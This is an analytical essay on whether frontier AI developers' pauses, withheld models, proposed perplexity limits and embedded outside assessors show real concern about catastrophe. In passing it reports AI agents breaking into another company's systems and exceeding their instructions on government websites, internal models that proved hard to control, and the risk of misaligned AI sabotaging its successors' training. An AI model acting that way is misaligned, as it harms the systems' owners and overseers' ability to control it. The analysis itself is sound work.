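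Legal risk and outside pressure could explain OpenAI's pauses without any fear of catastrophe. Its agents had broken into another company's systems, which exposed OpenAI to lawsuits. In September, it also had to warn federal agencies that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on government websites. Condon describes pressure from lawmakers and technical experts to slow down. Even executives who cared only about the value of their shares might have ordered the pauses to protect the company.

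OpenAI's hold on its largest run is better evidence of concern about catastrophe. OpenAI wanted to learn more about alignment before it created a more capable model, which it wouldn't have needed to do just to secure its computers. Axios reports that Altman also said unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment". But the hold followed a public embarrassment. The evidence would be much stronger if a company stopped a large run without an incident first, while its rivals continued.

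It is too early to know whether the caution will last. In the disaster game, players who moved to safety after a disaster often went back to a risky village later. OpenAI has changed its computer systems and procedures, which are harder to reverse than a player's choice of house. But a monitoring system that uses computing power every day will seem increasingly hard to justify if months pass without another serious incident.

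### Models held back from the public

Developers have also delayed releases or given new models to selected partners first. On November 24, 2026, Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. These models were far more powerful than the companies' public ones and had proved hard to control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop.

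A company that keeps a model away from customers loses sales to rivals that are selling theirs. The loss is smaller than it seems if the company can still use the model for its own research, which may help it build the next one sooner. Holding a model back also reduces only some of the danger. Suppose half the risk of catastrophe comes from customers who misuse a model and half from a misaligned model acting inside the company. Holding the model back removes only the first half. Anthropic notes that, in the near term, sabotage by misaligned AI is most likely to be possible inside AI companies, where models could influence how their successors are trained. In response to the Axios report, Anthropic made the similar point that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

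Releasing a model that hackers could use to attack banks would bring lawsuits and bad publicity, so even a purely selfish company might delay the release. It would have less reason to limit its own internal use of the model, where outsiders can't see the danger. Limiting internal use is therefore better evidence of concern about catastrophe than delaying a release. OpenAI's pauses in research are some evidence of this concern, since they stopped work that the public would never have noticed.

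When OpenAI concluded in September that Astra had reached the highest cybersecurity threshold in its framework, Critical, it prepared stronger safeguards for the model's release rather than giving the model up. OpenAI's *Safety* lists the introduction of GPT-6 Cyber, which is built for cybersecurity work, on November 5 and of a tool for tracking and stopping AI workloads four days later. Anthropic had already committed almost $900 billion to computing and infrastructure. These companies are spending on safeguards so that they can continue, which fits the forest managers' preference for reducing a risk over avoiding it.

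### Proposals for agreed limits

On November 30, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that developers agree on how far AI may exceed human abilities. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they call it "imperative" to continue building smarter AI but argue for limits on superintelligence. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve, and that a developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

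They want to measure progress by perplexity, as OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested a week earlier, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gives each word that actually comes next a probability of 1 in 4, its perplexity is 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely words. If it gives each one a probability of 1 in 2, its perplexity is 2. More precisely, for a text of n words,

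perplexity = (1/p₁ × 1/p₂ × ... × 1/pₙ)^(1/n)

where each p is the probability that the model gave to the word that came next. A lower score is better, so an agreed limit would be a score that no developer may go below without showing adequate safeguards.

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on December 4. He published Anthropic's scores and offered to work together, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also thought a limit on perplexity would push developers toward more reinforcement learning. That training can teach a model to pursue goals and use tools without making it much better at predicting text, so a developer could stay within the limit while its models became more dangerous.

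The proposal has not yet required OpenAI to give anything up, though it would if it took effect. Constantin points out that Altman and Brockman did not say what the first limit would be, who would check it, or what would happen to a developer that broke it. A limit slightly above today's best models would soon constrain the leading developers, while one far above them might not matter for years. Without a figure, outsiders can't tell which of these OpenAI would accept.

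Competition could explain the proposal in two ways. OpenAI says that it paused in September "at a real competitive cost", and shared rules would hold back its rivals too. A leading company might also like rules that newcomers find expensive to follow. But the race models suggest that a developer who sincerely feared catastrophe and believed that stopping alone would achieve nothing would make the same proposal.

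The US government seems unlikely to impose a limit soon. Condon reports that in September President Trump agreed with China's president, Xi Jinping, to share information on the dangers of AI, but then told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". Executives can therefore ask for binding rules with little risk that the government will impose them. Their requests will be better evidence of how they weigh the risk if they still support a rule once a government has drafted one that would delay their own next model.

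### Letting outsiders look

Anthropic and OpenAI have recently given outside assessors much more access. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that six METR staff would have access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as the organizations that would assess its systems from the inside. OpenAI also set out procedures for resolving disputes, talking to employees and disclosing conflicts of interest. It can redact confidential information and ask to delay publication.

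Anthropic's policy also requires outside review in some cases. Reviewers cannot have a financial interest in the company, and Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. But the policy requires a full review only if a risk report covers a model that could automate AI research and the report's public version omits important information.

One obvious reason for a company to invite a review is that a good one improves its reputation. The choice of METR suggests that Anthropic wanted more than praise, since METR had already criticized the industry's safety practices and published its harsh review five days after the announcement. The legal incentives are mixed, because an outside review helps a company show that it took reasonable care but also creates a public record of the faults it knew about.

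Assessors can correct an estimate that is too low and make it harder for executives to avoid bad news, but they can't make executives care about other people's losses or give up a lead. Giving them access is therefore good evidence that a company wants to know the risk, but weaker evidence that it would stop if the estimate were alarming.

### Meta, xAI and Chinese developers

Less is publicly known about what other developers have done. Meta disclosed its incident. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot assessment of the risk from AI agents inside AI companies, in which Meta, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI took part. In August, Axios listed what companies were doing and named only OpenAI as having paused any work. It also reported that all the frontier companies had signed a letter in favor of "pacing", which is a much smaller step than pausing.

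Musk's company xAI was not among the four participants in METR's assessment. xAI's risk management framework of August 2025 sets numerical limits on test results. For example, a model must give dishonest answers less than half the time on a test of honesty. This limit is easier to check than a "strong argument", but nobody knows how the score relates to the chance of catastrophe. Musk's high estimate of the risk of extinction has evidently not led to especially strict rules.

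METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes how many companies' policies include conditions for halting development. It compares twelve companies, including Meta and xAI but no Chinese developer. Chinese companies may have unpublished internal rules, but their rivals can't see them. The Chinese government can also order these companies to stop. According to ABC7, Beijing has rejected Amodei's call to curb China's AI development. American developers who want to continue can cite China as a reason.

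A company with a short public record doesn't necessarily take more risk than others. Companies that look for incidents and admit them will seem more dangerous than those that do neither, as with product recalls. Most of the evidence here comes from Anthropic and OpenAI because they publish the most, so it may make the industry look better than it is. When any one developer can act alone, the outcome may depend most on the one that least appreciates the danger, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse, and that developer may have published almost nothing.
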